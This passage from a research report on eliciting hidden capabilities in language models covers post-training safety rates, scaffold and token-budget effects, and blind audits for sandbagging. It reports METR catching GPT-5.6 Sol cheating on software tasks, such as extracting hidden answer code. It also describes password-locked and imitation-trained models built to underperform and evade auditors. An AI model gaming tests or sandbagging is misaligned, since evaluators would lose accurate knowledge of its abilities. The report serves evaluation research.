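| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
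| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT sharply lowers the rate of unsafe answers in both branches, DPO raises it, and RL usually lowers it somewhat. By this measure, the final Instruct model is less safe than it was after SFT. Some changes are small in absolute terms. On SORRY-Bench, the three Instruct checkpoints gave about 13, 23 and 17 unsafe answers to 436 requests. The doubling on AILuminate, from 4.8% to 9.8% of 1,200 requests, is harder to attribute to chance.

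The remaining five checkpoints were trained with RL directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO, each with different training data and rewards. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench range from 10.3% for the model trained to follow instructions to 55.7% for the one trained on general tasks, compared with 39.0% for the base model. So "RL" alone is too vague a label for a step in a list of combinations to test, because the choice of rewards can determine whether RL raises or lowers the unsafe rate.

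All these figures measure tendency rather than capability, and the base model's high rate may only mean that it had not yet been trained to refuse. Latif and colleagues provide good evidence that a model's tendency to comply can differ greatly from its ability. On SORRY-Bench's own scoring, a small instruction-tuned Qwen model complied with 13.1% of the original requests, but with 91.5% when the same requests were reworded in the most effective of 20 styles. The model's weights were the same both times, so the original score was a poor measure of what it was able to write.

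Even turning on Qwen3's built-in mode for written-out reasoning raised the unsafe rate, from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and by smaller amounts in three other sizes. In the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the rise was 1.7 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

The OLMo comparison also can't show which stage caused which change. The Instruct and Think branches used different data and training objectives. They were also tested differently. The base model received plain text while the later checkpoints received chat-formatted prompts, and Instruct models could write at most 1,024 tokens while Think models could write 12,000. Even within one branch, each stage changed both the data and the training method, so the rise after DPO could come from either. The rate goes up and down along the pipeline, which shows that testers can't assume steady progress.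 But the comparison can't show how much the order of stages matters, if at all, because the developers released checkpoints from only one order.

The same table also gives fairly strong evidence that the effects of safety training persist. SFT removed most of the base model's unsafe answers, and two further stages of training brought back only a small part of them. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly claims that, in models that act as agents, later training for helpfulness need not undo earlier safety training. If that holds widely, a developer could rely on an old safety test through at least some later stages. But persistence through a developer's own helpfulness training is little evidence that safety training would survive someone training the model specifically to stop refusing.

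### Predicting a later score from an earlier one

Evaluators could test fewer combinations if early checkpoints reliably predicted the abilities of finished models. But some tests may not work on an early checkpoint. Agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, are normally designed for models that follow instructions, and a base model only continues text. Evaluators could fine-tune the base model so that it can be tested, but this would also change the model they want to measure.

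In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) run such tasks on a base model, without changing any weights, by presenting each task as an unfinished log of someone's work. They take the first few steps from an instruction-tuned model's attempt and check that these don't give away the solution. The base model writes the next thought and command, a program runs the command and adds its output to the log, and the model continues from there. If the model tries to submit without having edited anything, or keeps repeating the same action, it gets one hint for each problem.

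Base models were surprisingly capable in this set-up. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in software projects, the best of six open base models fixed 39.2% of the bugs on an average attempt. Qin and colleagues also tracked their own model through five stages of pretraining. Its success rate rose from 10.2% to 27.3% during the third stage, then only slightly more, to 30.7% by the end. That stage introduced records of agents at work and also quadrupled the length of text the model trained on, so either change could have caused the increase. At several points, the method distinguished checkpoints that scored almost the same on conventional pretraining benchmarks.

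Qin and colleagues report that the ranking of models stayed the same after light SFT. This is useful to a developer choosing between base models, but it is a modest kind of prediction. A ranking can stay the same while every score changes, and a release decision depends on whether a score crosses a threshold. Light SFT is also about the gentlest step they could have chosen, and they gave every model the same one.

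The ranking was less stable when the scaffold changed. With SWE-agent, the best model was MiMo-V2.5 at 37.7%, ahead of Qwen3.5-35B at 34.2%. With OpenHands, Qwen3.5-35B led by 39.2% to 37.5%. Switching from SWE-agent to OpenHands also raised the score of the smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 11 points and lowered that of the older Qwen3-30B by 3. The two rankings were still similar overall, with a correlation of about 0.89, where 1 would mean identical. Someone using one scaffold to predict results in the other would have identified the strong and weak models correctly but badly misjudged Qwen3.5-9B.

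The success rate also depended on the number of attempts. With SWE-agent, Qwen3-30B fixed 7.4% of the bugs on an average attempt and 24.2% at least once in eight attempts. There was no bug that it fixed all eight times.

Acikgoz and colleagues tested whether scores before a much heavier training step predict scores after it. They prepared some student models with SFT and others with distillation, then gave all of them the same RL run. The two groups started RL with similar scores, with the SFT group slightly ahead on average. After 260 updates, every distilled student (38.5% to 43.1%) scored higher than every SFT student (33.4% to 36.8%). Distilled students also finished ahead in experiments with two smaller models, but there they had started ahead too.

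Within the distilled group, by contrast, the checkpoint with the highest accuracy before RL also had the highest afterwards, and the ones that had already declined finished lower. Early scores therefore seem to predict results after RL best when the models have had the same kind of training up to that point. A company that replaces Heron's SFT stage with distillation and keeps everything else the same could get a score reassuringly close to the old one at the next checkpoint, but a much more capable model after RL.

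## How the elicitation gap is measured

Even at a single checkpoint, a model's score depends on how hard the testers worked to get it. In the bug-fixing experiments above, one small Qwen model gained 11 points just from a different scaffold. The usual measure of this effect is a subtraction:

gap(B) = (best score found within budget B) − (score first measured)

Suppose Heron first scores 20% on a set of programming tasks. The company's testers spend two weeks on new prompts, a better scaffold and a little fine-tuning, and their best version scores 35%. They have measured an elicitation gap of 15 percentage points for two weeks of effort.

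The formula gives only a lower bound on the true gap, which may well be larger. As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out, completing a task shows that a system can do at least that much. Failing to find a better version is much weaker evidence that none exists. The testers may have tried forty set-ups out of an unlimited number, and a more skilled team might have reached 50% in the same two weeks.

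Even the lower bound can be too high, because the formula picks the highest of many noisy scores. If 20 prompts each give Heron a true success rate of 30%, and the testers try each prompt on 50 fresh tasks, the best of the 20 will score about 42% on average. The extra 12 points are due to luck and would vanish in a retest. Testers can avoid this error by choosing the best version on one set of tasks and measuring its score on another.

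The gap also depends on the score the testers start from. A careless first test makes the gap look larger than a careful one would, even if the best score is the same. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about one testing configuration unless it describes the elicitation. A reported gap compares two scores, so it needs a description of the elicitation for each.

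### Three units for the same gap

Percentage points are the simplest unit, but the measured gap then depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The same scaffold might add 15 points on tasks of medium difficulty and nothing on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard.

Testers can also report the gain as a share of the model's initial distance from a stronger reference model. Suppose a larger model trained with 16 times as much compute as Heron scores 50% in the original simple set-up. Heron started 30 points behind it and gained 15, so elicitation recovered half the distance. This share is easier to interpret than the 15-point gain alone, but it depends on how much work the testers put into the reference model. If the better scaffold also lifts the larger model to 70%, Heron has recovered only 30% of the distance. The share is most useful when researchers have hidden a capability themselves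 and therefore know the full score.

The gap can also be expressed as the extra training compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the compute-equivalent gain. They score a model trained with compute C without and with the improvement, then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the new score. The gain is C′/C.

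Usually no one has trained a model that matches the new score exactly, so the researchers have to interpolate. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the share of the distance gives the answer directly:

C′/C = R^share

Here R is how many times more compute the reference model used. For Heron, the gain is 16^0.5, or 4. Davidson and colleagues made this kind of estimate for a technique that checks each step of a maths solution instead of only the final answer. The technique added 8 points, while 200 times more training compute had added 20, so they estimated the gain at 200^(8/20), or about 8.

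This unit allows comparisons between unrelated tests, but it can give absurd results. If extra training compute barely helps on a test, even a modest improvement counts as equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text and then taking the most common of many answers was equivalent to 1,200,000 times more training compute on one maths benchmark and 6 times more on another. Davidson and colleagues concede that some of these estimates seem implausibly high. The unit also has no meaning for tasks that an unaided language model can't do at any size, such as those that require browsing the web or running code. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many agent scaffolds, although a scaffold is one of the easiest things for an outsider to add.

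### Where "5 to 20 times" comes from

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, introduces a checklist for such work. It credits "research" with finding improvements "comparable to increasing training compute between five and twenty times". This range probably comes from Davidson and colleagues' paper, whose abstract reports that most of the techniques surveyed beat a fivefold increase in compute and some beat a twentyfold increase. Both numbers in the abstract are minimums, but AISI's range presents 20 as an upper limit.

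Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They searched other papers for cases where a small model with some improvement outscored a larger model without it, so their estimates of the gain are minimums. One example was Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, maths and dates. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to more than 20 times the training compute, but the comparison doesn't show how much more. The tools made no significant difference on translation.

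The survey's range of "5 to 20 times" is a poor guide to how much further elicitation would improve a current model. Some gains were below five. On two benchmarks, showing a model a few solved examples helped only about as much as doubling the compute. Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their technique does well, which would push the survey's figures up. And the survey covers models from 2020 to 2023, when instruction tuning and step-by-step reasoning were still treated as additions to a model. Developers now build both into a model before its main tests, so evaluators can't expect to gain much from adding them again.

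The survey has less evidence on combinations. Its highest estimated gains came from combining several techniques, but Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in those estimates. They expected diminishing returns, so that two techniques that each gave a 5-fold gain would give less than a 25-fold gain together. They couldn't check this because few studies had reported both the separate and the combined results.

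Their data on AlphaCode, a programming model from DeepMind, show why such results are hard to find. AlphaCode's developers added six techniques, one at a time, to a version with 1 billion weights. The share of problems it solved went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. Three of the additions lowered the score, though two of those drops were small enough to be noise. Six techniques can be included or left out in 64 combinations, even ignoring order, and these results cover only seven. They can't show whether the apparently useless techniques helped later ones work, or whether leaving them out would have raised the score.

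### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published an experiment that measured the gap directly using GPT-4. METR assembled 195 fairly easy agent tasks in 12 families, such as building a simple web server, repairing a faulty one, and answering difficult science questions with web access. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and scores had levelled off by that point.

METR began with GPT-4's base model in a simple scaffold that could only run commands and Python code. It then swapped in the versions that OpenAI had post-trained, and after that improved the scaffold in several stages. The most elaborate scaffold had more tools and generated eight possible actions at each step. METR used a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings to choose among them.

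| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, simple scaffold | 5 ± 2% |
| GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training, simple scaffold | 30 ± 6% |
| The same post-trained model, METR's best scaffold | 38 ± 6% |

METR estimated that OpenAI's post-training added 26 points, about as much as METR gained by switching its best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-4. METR's own 8-point gain was roughly a third of the gain from that change in model generation.

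The 8-point gain from METR's work was not statistically significant. A rough calculation that treats the two error ranges as independent puts the true gain between about zero and 16 points. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once someone has fine-tuned it competently as an agent, but still expected substantial room for improvement.

The estimates could be wrong in either direction. METR spent only a day or two improving the base model's prompt, so the 5% is probably too low and the estimated effect of post-training too large. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and it left out obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations. The tasks also weren't particularly dangerous, and OpenAI had probably put less effort into improving GPT-4 at dangerous tasks, so easy gains might remain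 there.

More elicitation work doesn't always help. Two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse with GPT-4 than METR's simple scaffold did. An evaluator who had picked either one would have underestimated the model without making any obvious mistake.

METR also didn't report a score for the base model in its best scaffold, so we can't tell how much post-training and the scaffold interact. In the notation used earlier, it reported f(), f(post-training) and f(post-training, scaffold), but not f(scaffold). If f(scaffold) had been 13%, the two gains would add up. If it had been 6%, 7 of the scaffold's 8 points would have depended on the post-training.

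### Estimating the gap without closing it

A developer can't spend a year on elicitation before each release. In guidelines published the same month, METR proposes a shortcut. Evaluators first apply basic fine-tuning and the best scaffold available, then look at why the model still fails and sort the failures by whether further work would easily fix them.

METR calls a failure spurious if it has nothing to do with ability and has an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. Examples are refusals and bugs that cut off the task's instructions. A failure is real if it has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. A tradeoff is a failure with an easy fix that could hurt performance elsewhere. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens before it finishes, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes on other tasks.

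The evaluators first work on a development set of tasks, where they repeatedly identify the most important causes of failure and try to remove them by changing the prompt, the scaffold or the training. They must address every spurious failure. For other failures, they can stop once they have addressed all the major types, or the top five causes if fixing those only uncovers new ones. Then they run a separate test set, where they may still correct spurious failures but must leave real ones uncorrected. They choose whether to correct tradeoffs on both sets or only on the development set. Because the evaluators choose the set-up on other tasks, the lucky-prompt problem affects the test score much less.

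An outside reviewer can read the transcripts and check that the evaluators had a good reason for leaving each failure uncorrected. METR also treats a much higher score on the development set as a warning sign that the set-up fits those tasks too closely. It further warns that if the score falls after the evaluators exclude or repeat some runs, they may be trying to make the model look weak.

METR allows three ways to correct a spurious failure: fix it and rerun the task, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. The choice can change the result a lot. Say Heron completes 30 of 100 test tasks and refuses another 25. Counting the refusals as successes gives 55%. If the evaluators instead remove the refusals and rerun those tasks, Heron might complete only 10 of them and score 40%. The higher figure is the more cautious one to use in a safety decision, but it's no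 longer a lower bound on what Heron can do, because no one has seen it complete the other 15 tasks.

The procedure could also miss fixes that only work together. In the earlier chemistry example, further training and a better scaffold each added only a few points alone, but together they added 55. Evaluators who tried each separately on the development set could reasonably have recorded most of the failures as real. METR hadn't yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the types of failure behave as it expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and suggested checks such as trying the procedure on a model with a deliberately hidden capability.

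### What larger token budgets add

In June 2026, AISI published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a much larger study that changes only how models are used, not their weights. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how scores rise when a model can use more tokens on each task. In the main experiment, they ran all six models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on all five benchmarks under both feedback conditions. They did five runs per task in each condition, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs.

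All runs used one scaffold, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools where the benchmark provides them. Everything the model read and wrote counted toward the token limits. Whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary so that it could continue. It could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended early if a second model judged that the first was repeating itself.

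In one feedback condition, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other, it was told whether the answer was right, and a correct answer ended the run. On the medical benchmark, where answers can earn partial credit, it was told how many points it had scored.

For run number i, let sᵢ be the best score the run achieves and κᵢ the number of tokens it has used when it first achieves that score. The run's score at a budget of t tokens is

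Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

Averaging Sᵢ(t) over all runs gives a curve of score against budget. For example, if one run solves a task after half a million tokens, another after 2 million, a third after 8 million and a fourth never does, the average score is 25% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 50% at 5 million and 75% at 10 million. One set of long runs therefore also gives the score at every smaller budget.

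The table compares each benchmark's usual budget, or the top of the range where published budgets vary, with the study's limit. The gains are averages across models, in percentage points except for HealthBench, which has its own points scale. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
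|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

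The two large gains vary so much between models that an average of 12 points is a poor guide to any one model's gain. TerminalBench's small gain is also misleading, because its budget grew by only about a third. If the trend continued, a tenfold increase would add nearly as much there as on FrontierMath. SWE-Bench Pro's budget less than doubled, though its curve was fairly flat by then. Only HealthBench gained almost nothing even though its budget grew hundreds of times larger.

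To decide whether a curve was still rising at the limit, McFadyen and colleagues measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

A slope below 1 point per tenfold increase counted as levelling off. By this measure, all six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving, as were all ten tested on 71 hacking exercises, which AISI had run earlier with a limit of 50 million tokens. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network with a limit of 100 million tokens, three of five models were still improving. The two that had levelled off were the oldest, which seems to have reached the limit of its ability, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, which had already completed much of the attack.

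Results on the other benchmarks were more mixed. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off while the later ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, only Opus 4.6 was still improving without feedback; with feedback, Opus 4 was too. On SWE-Bench Pro, some curves were still rising, with no clear pattern. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

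The threshold for "still rising" is low, and these curves can never fall. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, which gave each model 60 runs per condition. One run solved in the second half of the budget is enough to pass the threshold. On TerminalBench, it takes two runs out of 430. The hacking results are more convincing because all ten models show the same pattern. They are also the most relevant to safety, since AISI's hacking scores probably understate what these models could do with more tokens.

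The crossed design can also show whether two changes interact. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it, an interaction of about 7 points. On FrontierMath, the interaction was about half a point. The variation between models is larger than either figure, but METR's 2024 experiment lacked this kind of comparison.

The elicitation gap can be close to zero for one kind of change and large for another. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the token budget added 0.3 points, while letting the model submit more than one answer added 14.4. Testers who increased only the token budget would have concluded that there was little more capability to elicit.

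The study credits a run with any correct answer it submitted, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. Someone who wants working code can run each answer and keep the one that works, but someone who wants medical advice usually can't tell which answer is right. The scores are therefore closer to what the programmer could get from the model.

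Scores also depend on how testers divide the tokens. Splitting the same total budget between ten runs, and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded, raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath the average rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse than they had with one long run. Each run needs enough tokens to make progress on the task, so using more runs can cancel out the benefit of a larger budget.

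The main limitation is that all five benchmarks used a single scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues regard their results as a conservative lower bound, and a flat curve might rise with a different scaffold, designed by either a person or a program. They also didn't fine-tune the models, so they couldn't measure how a larger budget would combine with further training. Newer models often gained more from large budgets, so a company that relies on the gap it measured for last year's model may underestimate the gap for this year's.

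The study also shows that published scores seldom come with enough detail to calculate a gap. Of the 61 sources reviewed, 69% gave no token budget and 46% didn't specify how many answers the model could submit. If a later tester gets a higher score than a source that omits these limits, they can't tell how much of the difference comes from better elicitation and how much from a more generous limit.

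### When the scoring rule matters more

Testers can also disagree about what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and estimated its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

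METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though every row uses the same model, scaffold and collected runs. The average gains in the AISI table were at most 12 percentage points, though these aren't directly comparable with time horizons. Sol's ranking here depends only on the rule. An estimate of 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

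METR considers none of the three figures robust. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more. A few results on long tasks can therefore change the estimate a lot, and discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of them.

Each rule also has a bias. Counting cheating as failure assumes Sol couldn't have done the task honestly, which may be wrong. Counting it as success measures how well Sol can get a passing score, whether or not it did the work. Discarding the attempts leaves only the tasks on which METR didn't catch Sol cheating, and those may be unusual. METR believes the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. If so, rerunning the same tasks with clearer rules might be a better way to learn about Sol's ability than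 any of the three calculations.

Undetected cheating can also make an elicitation gap appear where none exists. Suppose a team measures Sol at 11.3 hours, builds a new scaffold, and fails to notice the cheating in its second set of runs. The formula could give a gap of more than 250 hours even if the scaffold had not improved Sol's ability, so the result would no longer be a lower bound. METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, but based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

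## Experiments on capabilities known to be hidden

A measured elicitation gap is only a lower bound because nobody knows the best score a model could reach. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding a capability themselves. They train a capable model to do badly on certain tasks unless a trigger is present, then test how much of the capability an elicitation method recovers without the trigger. They know the model's score with the trigger, so they can measure how much the method missed.

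Suppose the company trains a copy of Heron that scores 20% on a set of tasks, but 60% when the prompt contains a secret phrase. A tester who doesn't know the phrase gets this copy to 50% after two weeks of work, recovering 30 of the 40 hidden points, or 75%. With an ordinary model, the same tester would have reported a gap of 30 points and not learned about the other 10.

A model organism, a term borrowed from biology, is a copy of a model in which researchers have hidden a capability. It gives them a fair way to compare elicitation methods, though the results depend on how they hid the capability.

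### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this experiment. The researchers trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They did this for programming, mathematics, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. They then tried to recover the hidden performance by fine-tuning the models without using the password.

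On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, it took a few hundred, perhaps because its answers are single letters, so each example carries little information and is easy to memorise. The exception was explaining code mistakes, where much of the skill stayed hidden even after many good demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues think this is because the model had reached its full performance through RL, which works better on this task than imitating reference answers.

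The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often scored well below its level with the password, and adding more examples didn't raise it to that level. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of an Anthropic evaluation of Claude 3 that used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. The same problem would affect any test for a skill that no available person or model can demonstrate well.

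RL needs only a way to score answers, not demonstrations, but it was less reliable. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code explanation when the locked model still got a reasonable number of answers right. On maths, the locked model rarely produced a correct solution because it was imitating a very weak model, so RL had few correct solutions to reinforce, as the reweighting formula in the first section would suggest.

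RL combined with SFT on mediocre demonstrations often reached a high score in fewer steps than RL alone. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a later study that used a weak model both to annotate the SFT examples and to supply the reward for the RL that followed. This recovered almost all the hidden performance of password-locked models. An evaluator who stopped after a disappointing result from SFT on weak demonstrations would have missed the performance that adding RL could recover.

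Training on one locked task often unlocked others. Demonstrations from one branch of maths restored performance in the other branches, and training on either maths or programming improved performance on the other, even when each had its own password. On MMLU, the transfer varied by subject. But training on a task that had never been locked did little to unlock the locked tasks.

### Tougher locks

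Password-locked models are fairly easy to unlock, so testing methods on them may make those methods look more effective than they are. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) introduced a model organism that is harder to unlock. It is based on circuit-breaking, which here means training that disrupts the model's internal computations whenever the password is missing. The paper compared prompting and fine-tuning with activation steering, in which researchers change the numbers a model computes between its input and output.

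On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden capability from models with either kind of lock, while steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the capability from the circuit-broken models. So the same type of technique can give a sound result on one test and a falsely low score on another, even against the same type of lock. *The Elicitation Game* concludes that combining techniques seems to improve elicitation, but recommends fine-tuning wherever possible.

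Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, also report gains from combining methods. They compared the activity of a model's attention heads, components that pass information between tokens, when it answered honestly and when a prompt gave it a reason to answer wrongly. Switching off the heads that lost the most connections recovered hidden capability in all four models they tested, and lowered honest scores by at most 1.25 points. Information about the heads also improved existing elicitation methods, both those that change the model's weights and those that change only how people use it. But when one technique unlocks a model, a second has little left to recover, so easily unlocked models may be a poor place to look for strong interactions between elicitation steps.

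How well steering works depends on the version of the technique. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) found in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that setting an internal quantity to the value it takes when the model answers honestly worked better than only nudging it in that direction. Setting the value recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions across eleven password-locked models of 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, about as much as fine-tuning did. On models released with *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral but only 44% for Gemma. It failed completely on circuit-broken models.

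In one small model, Le and colleagues gradually moved the internal quantity from its locked value to its honest one. The score stayed low for about half the distance, rose steeply around 60% of the way, and then levelled off. An evaluator who strengthened an intervention a little at a time might therefore see no change and stop just before it worked. This makes a flat curve weaker evidence than it appears to be that nothing is hidden.

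This technique also needs examples of the model performing honestly. Le and colleagues found the honest value by recording the model's internal state with the password present. Two to five pairs of honest and underperforming examples were enough, but an outside evaluator who doesn't know whether a model is hiding anything can't be sure of having even one honest example. Fine-tuning needs only correct answers, which can come from other sources.

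### A blind test

In the experiments above, the researchers knew which models they had locked, but evaluators normally don't know whether a model has hidden capabilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) therefore used a blind test. A red team of three to four people at AISI and its partner organisations prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to decide which ones were sandbagging and on which tests.

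The red team chose the tests and could give any model harmless quirks to confuse the blue team. After a 40-hour practice game, the blue team had 160 person-hours to examine the final five models without training them, then another 80 in which it could also fine-tune them on up to 16 correct demonstrations per test. A classification counted as correct if the blue team put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger, or at 50% or less for a benign model.

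| Model | What the red team had made | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with odd phrasing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

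Without training, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", one of the two sandbaggers. Its correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because the team was most suspicious of Oak on a reasoning test where the model wasn't sandbagging. With training, the team classified two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues think the rules encouraged the team to exaggerate, so its probabilities shouldn't be read as careful estimates.

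Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained it to imitate a real weaker model, down to the probabilities of individual tokens, so its mistakes looked like a small model's genuine mistakes. New prompts often improved the benign models more than they improved Cedar. In the practice game, the red team had based its sandbaggers on instructions to underperform. Their errors were more obvious, and the blue team caught one of the two without accusing any benign model.

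One method did point to Cedar before any training. The blue team had trained probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal state. The probes gave high readings on Cedar across many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's and Oak's habit of using double negatives. The team couldn't separate these false alarms from real signals and didn't rely on the probes.

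### What one demonstration recovered

Once the blue team was allowed to train the models, it fine-tuned Cedar on a single correct answer from each of several tests. Each time, Cedar scored higher than it did with the password, which convinced the team that Cedar was sandbagging. Oak responded in the same way, but the blue team ran out of time before training it on a hacking task. Taylor and colleagues ran that experiment only after the game, when they knew what to look for, and found that one demonstration raised Oak's score by 35 points.

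That gain is surprisingly large because Oak's password raised its score on the hacking tasks by only 13 points. By the recovered-gap measure, the training recovered about 270% of the performance the red team had hidden. A model can therefore be capable of more than its score with the password shows. The demonstration may have brought out skill that Oak didn't show even with the password, or it may have taught the model something about the test.

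Teaching was clearly part of the effect on one of the other tests. The models had to win or draw at noughts and crosses against an opponent that always responded the same way. A single demonstration showed them a sequence of moves that always won, and most of them improved greatly whether or not they had been sandbagging.

Training on one test sometimes improved performance on another. After training on a single demonstration from a set of hard science questions, Cedar improved by 17 points on the hacking tasks and by 41 points at noughts and crosses. But Cedar had been sandbagging broadly, whereas Oak sandbagged only on the hacking tasks, and its performance on those tasks barely changed after training on other tests.

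The blue team trained Oak on reasoning and programming and saw no improvement on the hacking tasks, so it wrongly lowered its probability that Oak was sandbagging on them from 75% to 45%. Greenblatt similarly found that training on some locked tasks usually unlocked others, but training on tasks that had never been locked did little.

A developer therefore can't use elicitation on one task to rule out hidden capabilities on another. If the company fine-tunes Heron on programming problems and finds no hidden skill there, Heron might still have hidden capabilities in virology. Each dangerous capability needs its own elicitation, with demonstrations from that subject. This makes a thorough evaluation considerably more expensive and may require demonstrations that the company would rather not produce.

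The blue team also made helpful-only versions of the models by training them to answer requests they would otherwise refuse. Refusals almost disappeared, but the sandbaggers' scores did not improve and generally fell. Earlier researchers had recovered models' hidden capabilities with this kind of training, though often using data much closer to the tests. A helpful-only model that never refuses a question about pathogens could therefore still be giving worse answers than it is capable of.

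Benign models also improved after training. Training on one demonstration raised Baobab's score on the science questions by 10 points, so the blue team continued to suspect it. The small model the team used as a trusted comparison also gained 10 points on a reasoning test. An increase therefore doesn't show that a model was sandbagging. This matters less for measuring capability, because the higher score is the relevant one either way. Taylor and colleagues recommend training models on the task to remove possible sandbagging, even before there is a reliable way to detect it.

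The game involved only one blue team and ten models, counting the practice round, which is too few to estimate how often evaluators would miss a sandbagger. Both final sandbaggers came from the same Llama model. Every test had clearly right and wrong answers, so it was easy to find a correct demonstration. Evaluators might not have one for an open-ended research task.

### When nobody installed the lock

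All these models underperform because someone trained them to. A model could also score below its ability because its training never made the skill easy to elicit, or, in principle, because it reasons that a low score would serve some goal. Recovering a deliberately hidden capability is only indirect evidence about those cases.

The password locks are probably simpler than natural causes of underperformance. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a locked model can follow a basic rule of doing well when the password is present and badly when it isn't. They had also trained most of their models to do the hidden task well before they locked them, which may have left the skill unusually easy to elicit. Because the locked models were imitating a weak model's real attempts at the task, RL usually had some good attempts to reward.

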